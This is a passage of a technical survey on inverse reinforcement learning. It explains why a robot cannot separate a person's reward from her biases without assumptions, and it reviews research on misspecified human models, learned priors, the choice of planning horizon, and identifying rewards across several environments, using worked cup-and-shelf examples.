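These methods succeed when the modeller has included the right kind of mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong ask whether enough data could spare the modeller from having to choose which kind to include. They imagine a robot that already knows what a person would do in every state and tries to divide her behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of her skills and biases.

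A person who always puts her cups on the shelf may want them there and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want them anywhere else and always choose the worst option by her own standards. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so it predicts the same actions. Every demonstration is therefore equally likely under both explanations, and the Bayes factor between them stays at 1 however much the robot observes.

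Preferring simple explanations does not necessarily solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Changing "choose the best" to "choose the worst" and putting a minus sign in front of the reward takes very little extra code, so the two explanations are about equally simple. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit difference would still favor the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1, but the argument gives no reason to expect the shorter explanation to be the true one.

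Mindermann and Armstrong also describe three explanations that are close to the shortest possible.

| Planner | Reward | Implied goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always behaves as she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The broadest possible |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | The narrowest possible |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she does |

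Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the demonstrator's behaviour, which any explanation has to contain. The true explanation must also specify her biases in detail. For example, psychologists have found that seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore conjecture that the true explanation is probably not among the simplest, and they support this with examples rather than a proof.

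They argue that a robot therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. Few would hesitate to reject the explanation that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. But sometimes two explanations are both plausible, such as the fixed habit and the insistence on one spot in the cup example.

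The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a robot with unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Asking her what she wants would add nothing, since the table already includes her answers. He argues that finding even a reasonable approximation of her goals would still be an unsolved problem.

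The usual remedy is a more accurate model of the demonstrator's behaviour, but this does not help a robot do better than she does. A perfect model of someone who spills her coffee predicts the spill, and a robot that copies it will spill coffee too. To do better, the robot needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies the parts of her behaviour to leave out. Christiano writes that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that simple noise models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city. Putting cups on a shelf is more like driving, although the demonstrator's habits can still mislead a robot.

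Steinhardt and Evans describe how choosing the model that predicts best can favour one with the wrong goal. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model with the right goal should do better, but small errors in its account of her plan could reduce its accuracy below 99 per cent.

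Bayes' rule is a less strict test than a simple count of correct predictions. If the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives its prediction a probability of 99 per cent each day, its mistake on the last day divides its likelihood by 100. The model with the right goal then has the higher likelihood if it gives her action each day a probability above about 94.6 per cent. If the recording stops after 99 days, the model with the right goal needs more than 99 per cent. If it falls short, the robot would mistake the means for her goal.

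### What a robot has to assume

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This stops the robot from attributing a different bias to the person in each task, but it doesn't rule out that the person always chooses the worst option. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows her reward in some of the tasks.

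They tested both approaches on simulated people in grids of 196 squares, seven of which had positive or negative rewards. The people were optimal, short-sighted, naive or sophisticated about temptation, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half also made Boltzmann errors. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the robot then looked for the rewards that best explained their behaviour. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a robot could earn by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

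| What the robot assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| An optimal person | 67.0% |
| A Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| A nearly optimal person, as a starting point for learning | 85.0% and 86.4% (two versions) |
| No starting point | −3.9% and 2.6% (two versions) |

The last row shows that Mindermann and Armstrong's warning applies in practice. The robot learned almost nothing useful about the person's rewards when it had no reason to believe she was roughly competent.

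The two methods that learned the bias lost some reward because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal person, they reached 86.9 and 86.2 per cent of the maximum reward, while an exact planner reached 98.1 per cent. The exact planner contained no model of people's biases, but it still scored between 96 and 99 per cent for naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident people who made no random errors. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it scored 8.7 per cent.

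Unmodelled biases therefore did much less harm here than in Chan and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the scoring was different. A robot can earn nearly the maximum reward by finding the best square and staying there, even if it misjudges how much most squares are worth, whereas log loss penalises that misjudgement. Neither score shows whether the inferred goal was too narrow or too broad. The learning methods also used 8,000 demonstrations, so their results provide little evidence about learning from three.

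If no model of a person will be perfect, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can do almost as much harm as possible. They showed that when actions can vary continuously, as the position of a cup can, for any set of demonstrations there is a person who differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong.

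Hong and colleagues' construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. For instance, a robot may assume that a woman with the broad goal is equally likely to put a cup anywhere along a one-metre shelf, when she actually has an extra 0.1 per cent chance of putting it within one particular micrometre. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and her behaviour is only 0.006. But if the recorded cup stands in that micrometre, the robot underestimates the likelihood of her broad goal by a factor of 1,000. It could then strongly favour a narrow goal centred on that part of the shelf. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and this woman would leave a cup there only about once in a thousand times.

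They also prove a more reassuring result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) × the divergence between the model and the person's behaviour

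where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. The guarantee is weak if her behaviour hardly depends on what she wants.

In the ten-place kitchen, let the leftmost shelf spot be worth 1 and each of the other four shelf spots θ, so that θ = 0 is the narrow goal and θ = 1 the broad one. A woman with the broad goal and β = 2 should put 18 per cent of her cups in the leftmost spot. The table shows what a robot infers from unlimited cups if she favours that spot out of habit and the robot doesn't allow for the habit.

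| Share of cups in the leftmost spot | Divergence from the robot's model | Inferred θ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.93 | 0 |

A slight habit makes the inferred goal slightly too narrow, and if the habit is strong, the robot concludes that the other spots are worth nothing. The theorem would not apply if she used the leftmost spot every time, whatever her goal. It assumes that a robot with the correct model of her behaviour could identify a single best reward, but this robot could not, because her behaviour would fit every value of θ equally well.

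Hong and colleagues tested whether small model errors stay harmless with more realistic biases. In three gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go past lava to a goal worth more. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice. A robot that doesn't account for this bias will tend to overestimate the goal's value, and so infer that the waypoint is less acceptable and the person's aims are narrower than they really are. Short-sighted people favoured the waypoint, which tends to make the robot underestimate the goal instead. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the robot's model of the person became less accurate.

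Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a spacecraft on a pad in a game, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumes the players were aiming for the crash site will infer the wrong position for the pad, which is a different goal rather than a narrower or broader one. The robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards the policy that imitated them.

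## Priors learned from earlier tasks

When one demonstration fits dozens of goals equally well, the prior determines which one the robot infers. Someone who watches a neighbour put a cup on a shelf can usually guess the goal because they have seen many other kitchens. A robot can similarly learn its prior from earlier tasks, or take one from a model trained on people's text and images. Both approaches have improved learning when only one to five demonstrations are available. But after a single demonstration, the inferred goal may depend almost entirely on the prior, including anything unusual about the tasks it came from.

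### The priors in older algorithms

Older IRL algorithms have priors too, although most of them make no mention of one. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that five of these algorithms amount to looking for the single reward with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In each case the likelihood has the form

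P(D | R) ∝ exp(β f(D, R))

where f measures how well the reward R fits the demonstrations D.

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories | How far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible total under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning (simplified) | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest lead of R's best policy over the demonstrations on any one feature | Uniform |
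| Policy matching | Squared differences between predicted and recorded actions | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | The log-probability of the recorded trajectories | Uniform |

As with the list of goals in the cup example, a uniform prior over rewards can strongly favour narrow goals. Suppose the reward for each of the five shelf spots is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that all five rewards lie within 0.1 of each other is 0.05 per cent, while the probability that one exceeds all the others by at least 0.1 is 59 per cent. Before any demonstration, this prior therefore favours a single best spot over near-indifference by more than 1,000 to 1.

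A robot that treats the spots as unconnected also can't generalise from one spot to another. When a person puts a cup in the leftmost spot, the robot raises its estimate of that spot's reward and lowers its estimates for the neighbouring spots, because the person could have used them and didn't. A robot with experience of many kitchens could learn that spots on the same shelf usually have similar rewards, so a cup in one spot would also raise its estimates for the others.

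Choi and Kim's experiments suggest how much the right prior can help. They drew rewards for simulated grids from a Gaussian distribution and gave the learner ten 50-step recordings. Using Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, they compared a uniform prior with the Gaussian that had generated the rewards. The correct prior led to a smaller loss of value in five of six settings. With 1,024 unknown weights, it reduced the loss from 2.17 to 0.87. With 36 weights, the two priors did about equally well (0.13 for the uniform prior and 0.16 for the correct one).

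Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate to the posterior mean because the mean includes rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. In their example, five states stand in a row with a large reward at the right-hand end, and the demonstrator always heads right. In the leftmost state, the best policy for the posterior mean is to stay put, even when the prior is centred on the true reward, whereas the MAP estimate gives the correct policy. But a MAP estimate discards every goal except the most probable one, so the robot no longer takes into account the small probability that the broad goal is correct. In the earlier example, that probability led the robot to use the rest of the shelf when a plate was in the way.

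### Learning where to start

A reward function computed directly from images has far more parameters than a few demonstrations can determine. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) uses many related tasks to find good starting values for them.

Their reward function is a neural network with parameters θ. For each training task, the algorithm divides the demonstrations into two groups and adjusts the parameters to make the first group more probable:

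φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the negative log-probability of the first group under the maximum-entropy model, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. The algorithm then computes the second group's probability under the new parameters φ, and changes θ so that the same kind of step would have made the second group more probable. After many tasks, a few steps from θ should produce a reward that also predicts demonstrations the learner has not used. Because the learner takes only a few steps, the new parameters stay close to θ. In simple models this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ, but for neural networks it is only roughly equivalent.

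The first test used small maps with a goal object, two obstacles and several kinds of terrain. The learner saw demonstrations on one map and then had to navigate another with the same objects in different places, so memorising the route would not help. With the learned starting point, it did about as well on the new map as on the old one. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the other methods overfitted, doing well on the old map and badly on the new one. A network trained from scratch matched the learned starting point after 20 or more demonstrations. The learned starting point also gave the best results when the maps contained objects absent from the training tasks.

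The second test used simulated houses, where the robot had to go to an object or room, or fetch an object and take it somewhere else. The training set had 1,004 tasks, and the learner received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Starting point | Fetching, familiar houses | Going somewhere, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Going somewhere, new houses |
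|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Learned by the new method | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Most of the benefit came from the fetching tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues also report overall success rates of 77.3 per cent in familiar houses and 82.6 per cent in new ones, but these don't match the rates for each type of task. The totals should be about 72 and 80 per cent, based on the mix of tasks in the other rows. Either way, the method did better than training from scratch, which reached 65.4 and 76.5 per cent.

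The new houses were only partly unfamiliar. The reward network received images in which every pixel was already labeled with one of 61 object labels, and the method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Training from scratch did better in the new houses than in the familiar ones, so the new houses may not have been harder.

### A vision-language model that proposes goals

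*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) takes its prior from a vision-language model, a system that learns from large collections of images and text and can write both prose and code. The model receives a video of the demonstration, a description of the objects in the first frame, a list of properties and relations it may use, and some example programs. It outputs short Python programs that each describe a possible task. For instance, a program for "move the circles to the corners" checks each object and, if it is a circle, adds "this object is in a corner" to the list of goals. The same program therefore works in a scene with different circles.

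A planner then calculates how well each program explains the demonstration. It runs the program on the first frame to obtain a concrete goal g and looks for plans that would achieve it. The method assumes that a demonstrator with this goal chooses a plan with probability

P(plan | g) = exp(−β C(plan)) / Σ exp(−β C(plan′))

where C is a plan's cost, based on the distance travelled and the number of times the demonstrator grasps an object. This is the Boltzmann rule with costs in place of rewards. The alternatives in the denominator are the plans the planner has found, so they form the choice set.

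In one demonstration, someone moves a green circle to the left and then takes a purple circle to the top right corner. If the green circle was blocking the route, the goal "purple circle to the corner" explains both moves. If the route was clear, moving the green circle was wasted effort under that goal but necessary under the narrower goal "green circle to the left, then purple circle to the corner". The planner therefore treats an unnecessary detour as evidence of an additional goal, much as participants did in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments.

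Comparing every small movement with its alternatives would take too much computing, so the method reduces the recording to a series of facts, such as "the gripper holds the circle" and "the circle is in the corner". This allows for imperfect execution, because the method accepts any movement that produces the right facts in the right order, however shaky it is. But it assigns zero probability to any goal the demonstration never reaches. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down somewhere else, the robot cannot infer that they wanted it on the coaster. It can if they first put the mug in the wrong place and then move it to the coaster.

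Even that allowance may be very small. In the simulated tasks, each grasp adds 80 to the cost of a plan, and β is 0.5. Taken literally, these settings make a plan with one unnecessary grasp e⁴⁰ (more than 10¹⁷) times less probable than the same plan without it. If a demonstrator moved the wrong object by mistake, any proposed program that made this object part of the task would be very strongly favored over programs that left it out.

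The method also contains a version of the size principle. Suppose two programs differ only in that one adds a condition, such as keeping a cup upright. The planner estimates how often someone following the less demanding program would meet the extra condition by chance. If that would happen one time in five, a demonstration that meets the condition favours the more demanding program by a factor of 5, even if meeting it takes no extra effort. An earlier version of the paper leaves this factor out of its likelihood formula but gives the same success rate for three demonstrations on the simpler tasks, so the simulated results don't show how much the factor matters.

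The scores then go back to the vision-language model, which revises its programs. After three rounds, the robot uses the highest-scoring program.

### What the planner adds

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks of sliding coloured shapes around a table. In 25, the learner mainly had to work out which objects should go where. The other ten also involved conditions or sequences, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise. The comparison method used the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the planner's scores. Each program had to work with three new sets of objects, each in five arrangements.

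| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success without the planner's scores | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 simpler tasks | 1 | 18.7% | 30.4% |
| 25 simpler tasks | 3 | 22.4% | 58.9% |
| 10 harder tasks | 3 | 14.5% | 24.0% |

Two extra demonstrations made little difference without the planner, but with it they nearly doubled the success rate on the simpler tasks. The difference on the harder tasks is less certain, at about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of runs were independent. The vision-language model can suggest plausible goals, but it seems to need an explicit likelihood to make good use of more evidence.

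Some of the successful programs described goals that were too narrow. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of "top right corner" when the real goal was either of the top corners. This counts as a success because an object in the top right corner is also in a top corner. The opposite mistake, inferring "a top corner" when the person wanted the top right one, would fail whenever the robot chose the left. Inferring a goal that is too narrow may therefore not lower the success rate.

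Zandonati and colleagues also measured how often the inferred program matched the real task. A language model compared the two, and people checked its comparisons. The method matched the task more often after three demonstrations than human volunteers did after one. They also report that it reached the human level with the same number of demonstrations as the volunteers if a match by any of its five best programs counted. This comparison favors the method, because each of the 23 volunteers in the analysis gave only one answer.

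In another test, a person used a virtual-reality headset to operate a real robot arm and demonstrate four sorting and tidying tasks, each lasting two to four minutes. The method found the right program in 75 per cent of trials with either one or three demonstrations. There were 12 trials, but it succeeded on the same three tasks each time, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on other tasks. In reconstructions of new scenes, the inferred programs succeeded 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10 per cent, and none of the programs matched the real task.

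The version without scores did slightly better when the researchers removed the detailed description of the scene from its instructions. They think the vision-language model had been fitting its programs too closely to that scene. If so, knowledge of many other tasks did not stop the model from overfitting to the current one.

### Planning less far ahead

A learner can also reduce overfitting without earlier tasks by assuming that the demonstrator looked less far ahead than she did. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies this by lowering the learner's discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward five steps away counts for 95 per cent of its value, so the learner can explain an odd turn by a reward almost anywhere on the map. At γ = 0.5, the same reward counts for 3 per cent, so only rewards close to the turn can have much effect.

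Their main theorem limits how much value the robot can lose by following the policy it has learned instead of the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(|S| |Π_γ| / δ) / 2N) + R_max × (1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ))

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, γ₀ is the demonstrator's own discount factor, N is the number of recorded actions and |S| is the number of states. |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some allowed reward when the discount factor is γ. The first term is the error from having too little data. It increases with γ because more policies could be optimal and small errors in the reward add up over more steps. The second term is the error from using a lower discount factor than the demonstrator's, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The best γ can therefore be lower than γ₀.

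The theorem explains why this can happen but is little help in choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99, the worst possible loss is 100 times R_max. For 100 states, 100 recorded actions and δ = 0.05, the theorem's limit on the loss never falls below about 99 times R_max, even if only one policy were possible.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu prove that the number of policies grows from one at γ = 0 to nearly all possible policies as γ approaches 1, but this claim also needs a strong assumption. There is one policy at γ = 0 only if, in each state, the same action gives the highest immediate reward under every allowed reward function. If that action can differ between reward functions, a learner with no foresight can explain any behaviour with the narrowest reward in Mindermann and Armstrong's list, and shortening the horizon does not exclude that reward.

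The experiments provide better evidence. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu tested two algorithms, Ng and Russell's and maximum-entropy IRL, on ten random examples of each of four kinds of simulated grid. They counted an error for each state in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. The true discount factor, γ, was 0.99, and the best one for learning was lower in every task and with every amount of data. When data was limited, the number of errors usually fell at first as γ increased, then rose sharply.

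The best horizon was long with very few recorded actions, shorter with a moderate number and longer again with more. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu explain that when most states are missing from the recordings, the learner needs a long horizon to work out what to do in them. So a very short horizon may be a poor choice when there are only one or two demonstrations.

They suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, learning from 80 per cent of the recorded actions and testing each value on the rest. In their experiments, this worked nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. But the test actions come from the same environment, where a narrow goal and a broad one may lead to the same behaviour. A low γ, which gives a short horizon, could also encourage narrow goals. At γ = 0.5, the reward for putting a cup on a shelf ten steps away is worth only 0.1 per cent of its full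 value at the start. If the learner also assumes some noise, it may explain the first steps better by rewarding the squares along the route. It would then have learned to follow that route, which would not help if the shelf were moved.

### Short descriptions and inherited habits

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* instructs its vision-language model to write short, abstract and reusable programs. But a short program can describe a narrow goal, just as a short logical formula can. A program for "move the green objects to the left" needs a line that checks each object's colour. Deleting that line gives a shorter program, "move every object to the left", whose goal is narrower because fewer arrangements satisfy it. With one green object and two others, each on the left or the right, four arrangements satisfy the longer program and one satisfies the shorter. If every object in the demonstration were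 green, both programs would fit, and a preference for short programs would favour the narrower goal.

The length of a program also depends on how easily the programming language can express an idea. In the published examples, checking whether an object is green takes one line, while finding the largest object needs an eight-line function to calculate areas. Suppose someone moves an object that is both the largest and the only green one. If every extra line halved a program's prior probability, the prior would favour the colour rule by more than 100 to 1, whether or not people care more about colour than about size.

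A prior learned from data has the opposite weakness, because it reflects the earlier tasks even when the new one is different. In Xu, Ratner and colleagues' experiment, for example, ordinary pre-training optimized one set of parameters across all the training tasks, then adjusted them to the new task. With five demonstrations, this did worse in all four columns of the table than starting from random values, so the earlier training had left the network harder to correct than an untrained one.

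The cup example shows how large this effect can be after one demonstration. Suppose one robot has learned from homes where 90 per cent of owners want their cups in one spot, and another from homes where 10 per cent do. With the divided prior and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, the first cup again leaves the odds unchanged, so the first robot still favours the narrow goal by 9 to 1 and the second the broad goal by 9 to 1. After three cups in the same spot, the first robot favours the narrow goal by 225 to 1 and the second favours it by 2.8 to 1.

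The robots may also have learned the wrong percentages. Suppose that 20 owners in 100 insist on one spot, and another 60 would accept any spot but always use the same one out of habit. Recordings from these homes would show 80 people always using the same spot. A robot that learned its prior from the recordings alone could conclude that 80 per cent of owners have the narrow goal, when only 20 per cent do, and it would start with that error in every new kitchen.

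## Showing a task in several environments, or in order to teach

However many times a robot watches its owner put cups in the same spot in the same kitchen, it can't tell whether she insists on that spot or just finds it convenient. It can learn more if the kitchen changes, or if she chooses her demonstrations to make her goal clear.

### Moving the table

In the earlier convenience example, reaching any shelf spot other than the leftmost lowers the person's reward by 0.2. If she never makes mistakes, she therefore uses the leftmost spot whether she wants only that spot or would accept any spot on the shelf. Suppose the leftmost spot is the easiest because she picks up the cups from a table at that end. If someone moves the table to the right end, the rightmost spot becomes the easiest, and a single cup is then enough to tell the two goals apart. She puts it in the rightmost spot if she would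 accept any spot, but still carries it to the leftmost if she wants only that one, because a reward of 0.8 is better than nothing.

Changing the layout also helps when she makes mistakes. With β = 5 and a robot that accounts for her effort, a cup in the leftmost spot favours the narrow goal by 6 to 1 after the move, up from 2.4 to 1. A cup in the rightmost spot favours the broad goal by 25 to 1.

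Putting a plate in the leftmost spot would expose a habit of using it. Moving the table may not, since someone used to the left end might keep going there. If she wants only the leftmost spot, the rest of the shelf is worth no more to her than the floor, so with nine places left and no difference in effort, she would choose the shelf four times in nine. If she has the broad goal and makes no mistakes, she always chooses the shelf. Each cup she puts there therefore favours the broad goal by 2.25 to 1. If her choices are independent, six such cups outweigh the factor of 125 in favour of the narrow goal that a robot that ignores habits computes from three cups in the leftmost spot.

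### What unlimited behaviour can settle

A reward is identifiable if unlimited behaviour of a given kind would determine it, up to differences that don't matter for the purpose. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only which actions are best. If she always puts the cup on the shelf, the robot can't tell whether the counter would be nearly as good as the shelf or as bad as the floor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when each state has a single best action, a reward that gives any positive number to that action and 0 to all others explains her behaviour perfectly.

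Chan and colleagues proved that her mistakes can reveal how strong her preferences are if the robot knows β. Suppose the shelf is worth 2 to her, the counter 1 and the floor 0. With β = 1, she puts cups there 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. If the counter were worth 0, the figures would be 79, 11 and 11 per cent. The robot would have to watch her place many cups to tell these cases apart.

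Cao and colleagues study the harder problem in which each action also affects what the person can do later. Their demonstrator maximises her reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, with weight λ. She then follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, and her action values take her own future randomness into account. Suppose the robot knows exactly how often she takes each action in every state, which it could learn only from unlimited data. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function explains her behaviour and gives the states those values:

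f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is how often she takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Since v can take any value in each state, her behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but her action frequencies give only 20 independent numbers.

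Some numbers are still undetermined because reward can be moved between now and later without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose a reward function fits her behaviour with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. We can subtract 0.9 from the reward for every action that ends with the cup on the counter, and add 1 to the reward for whatever she does next while it is there. Putting the cup on the counter now earns 0.9 less, but her next action earns 1 more, which is worth 0.9 when discounted by one step. The two changes cancel, so both reward functions predict the same behaviour.

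The added penalty and bonus stop cancelling if the counter becomes slippery and half the cups slide onto the floor. Under the altered reward, each attempt still loses an extra 0.9 but regains only 0.45 on average, so the demonstrator should use the counter less. Her behaviour in the slippery kitchen can therefore rule out one of the two rewards.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the robot knows the person's behaviour in two environments with the same states, actions and reward, but different transition probabilities (T and T̃) or discount factors (γ and γ̃). Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if

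w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. For such a pair, either no reward explains both sets of behaviour, or exactly one does, up to adding the same number everywhere. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the condition can fail: an adjustment that goes unnoticed in one environment matches an adjustment that goes unnoticed in the other.

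The slippery counter doesn't meet the condition, because the same trick with the sink would still work in both kitchens. Changing her discount factor, which sets how far ahead she looks, can be enough. If she can move the cup from any place to any other in one step, two different discount factors make the pair value-distinguishing. The robot might watch her once when she is in a hurry and once when she has time, but it would need to know both discount factors. The observations could also come from different people who want the same thing, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

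The theorem assumes exact frequencies, but observed frequencies contain sampling error. Cao and colleagues note that small errors matter more when the two environments give nearly the same equations. Suppose β = 2 and she would otherwise use the counter half the time. If half the cups slide off, the robot needs about 20 choices for the difference between the two rewards to reach twice its standard error. If one cup in a hundred slides off, it needs about 50,000.

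Demonstrations in two environments also don't correct a wrong model of the person. If she uses the leftmost spot out of habit in both kitchens, her behaviour still fits the narrow goal.

### Letting the robot choose the environment

If demonstrations are hard to get and rearranging the room is easy, the robot can choose where to ask for the next demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a fixed list of environments that share a reward but differ in what actions do. The robot picks one, receives demonstrations there, updates its estimate of the reward and picks again. The aim is to learn a reward that leads to good behaviour even in the worst environment on the list.

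For each environment, the method calculates how much the person's behaviour would change in response to each possible small change in her reward. If a change in reward wouldn't affect her behaviour in an environment, more demonstrations there can't help the robot detect it. The robot first goes through the list of environments in order, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose it has 100 units of information about her attitude to lava and one unit about her attitude to the counter. A room that offers ten more units about lava has a gain of 0.1, while a room that offers two more about the counter has a gain of 2, so the robot picks the room with the counter.

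Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. An environment outside the list can have a further loss that more demonstrations don't reduce, if behaviour there depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals.

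This guarantee is of little use when there are few demonstrations, because it applies only once the robot has enough information about every part of the reward that the list can reveal. With the experiments' settings and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires more than ten million rounds of one demonstration each. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the required warm-up is conservative, and in practice they use a third of the budget for it.

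Their experiments used 100 rounds. In one set, the robot could choose from ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the "mixed" sets, some environments were much more alike than others.

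| Where the demonstrations came from | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative environment, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using more than one environment mattered more than choosing the environments carefully, which made a large difference only in the mixed sets, where some environments repeated information that others had already provided. The last two rows show that when all the demonstrations came from one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than the copied actions did. This weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards, which is that they transfer better than copied behaviour.

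In another test, the robot could choose among 100 mazes, each with three goal squares of different value. Without a warm-up, the active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated person wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. The plate on the shelf works similarly, since what she does when she can't have the leftmost spot shows whether she cares about the others. But each demonstration had 100 steps, so even 20 of them contained 2,000 actions, and the robot knew the simulated person's β.

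The theory does not cover flawless demonstrators, because it relies on noise to reveal the size of reward differences within each environment. Villin and colleagues suggest approximating a flawless demonstrator with a high β, but a higher β also increases the constants in the guarantee.

### Learning from corrections

A person who never makes mistakes can still reveal how strongly she prefers something if the environment varies. Suppose she prefers the leftmost spot to the rest of the shelf by some amount between 0 and 1. If the robot arranges the kitchen so that the leftmost spot takes 0.5 more effort to reach than the nearest one, her choice shows whether her preference is above or below 0.5. The robot can then try 0.25 or 0.75, depending on her choice. After seven such kitchens, it knows the amount to within 0.01.

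Amin, Jiang and Singh study this kind of learning in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to Cao and colleagues, the paper shows that suitably chosen environments make it possible to identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. In the shelf example, effort sets the scale.

In repeated IRL, the robot faces one task after another, and the person gives a demonstration whenever it acts wrongly. Villin and colleagues report that Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes even when an adversary picks the tasks. The shelf example shows why such a limit is possible. The robot keeps a range of possible values for her preference and acts as if the midpoint were correct. Whenever that leads to a mistake, her demonstration eliminates more than half of the range. The robot can therefore make at most six mistakes that each lower her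 reward by more than 0.01, however many kitchens it works in. This limit requires flawless demonstrations, because one error could permanently eliminate the true value.

Corrections are also less useful for fixing goals that are too narrow. If the robot wrongly thinks that only the leftmost spot is acceptable, the person has no reason to correct it until something else occupies that spot.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

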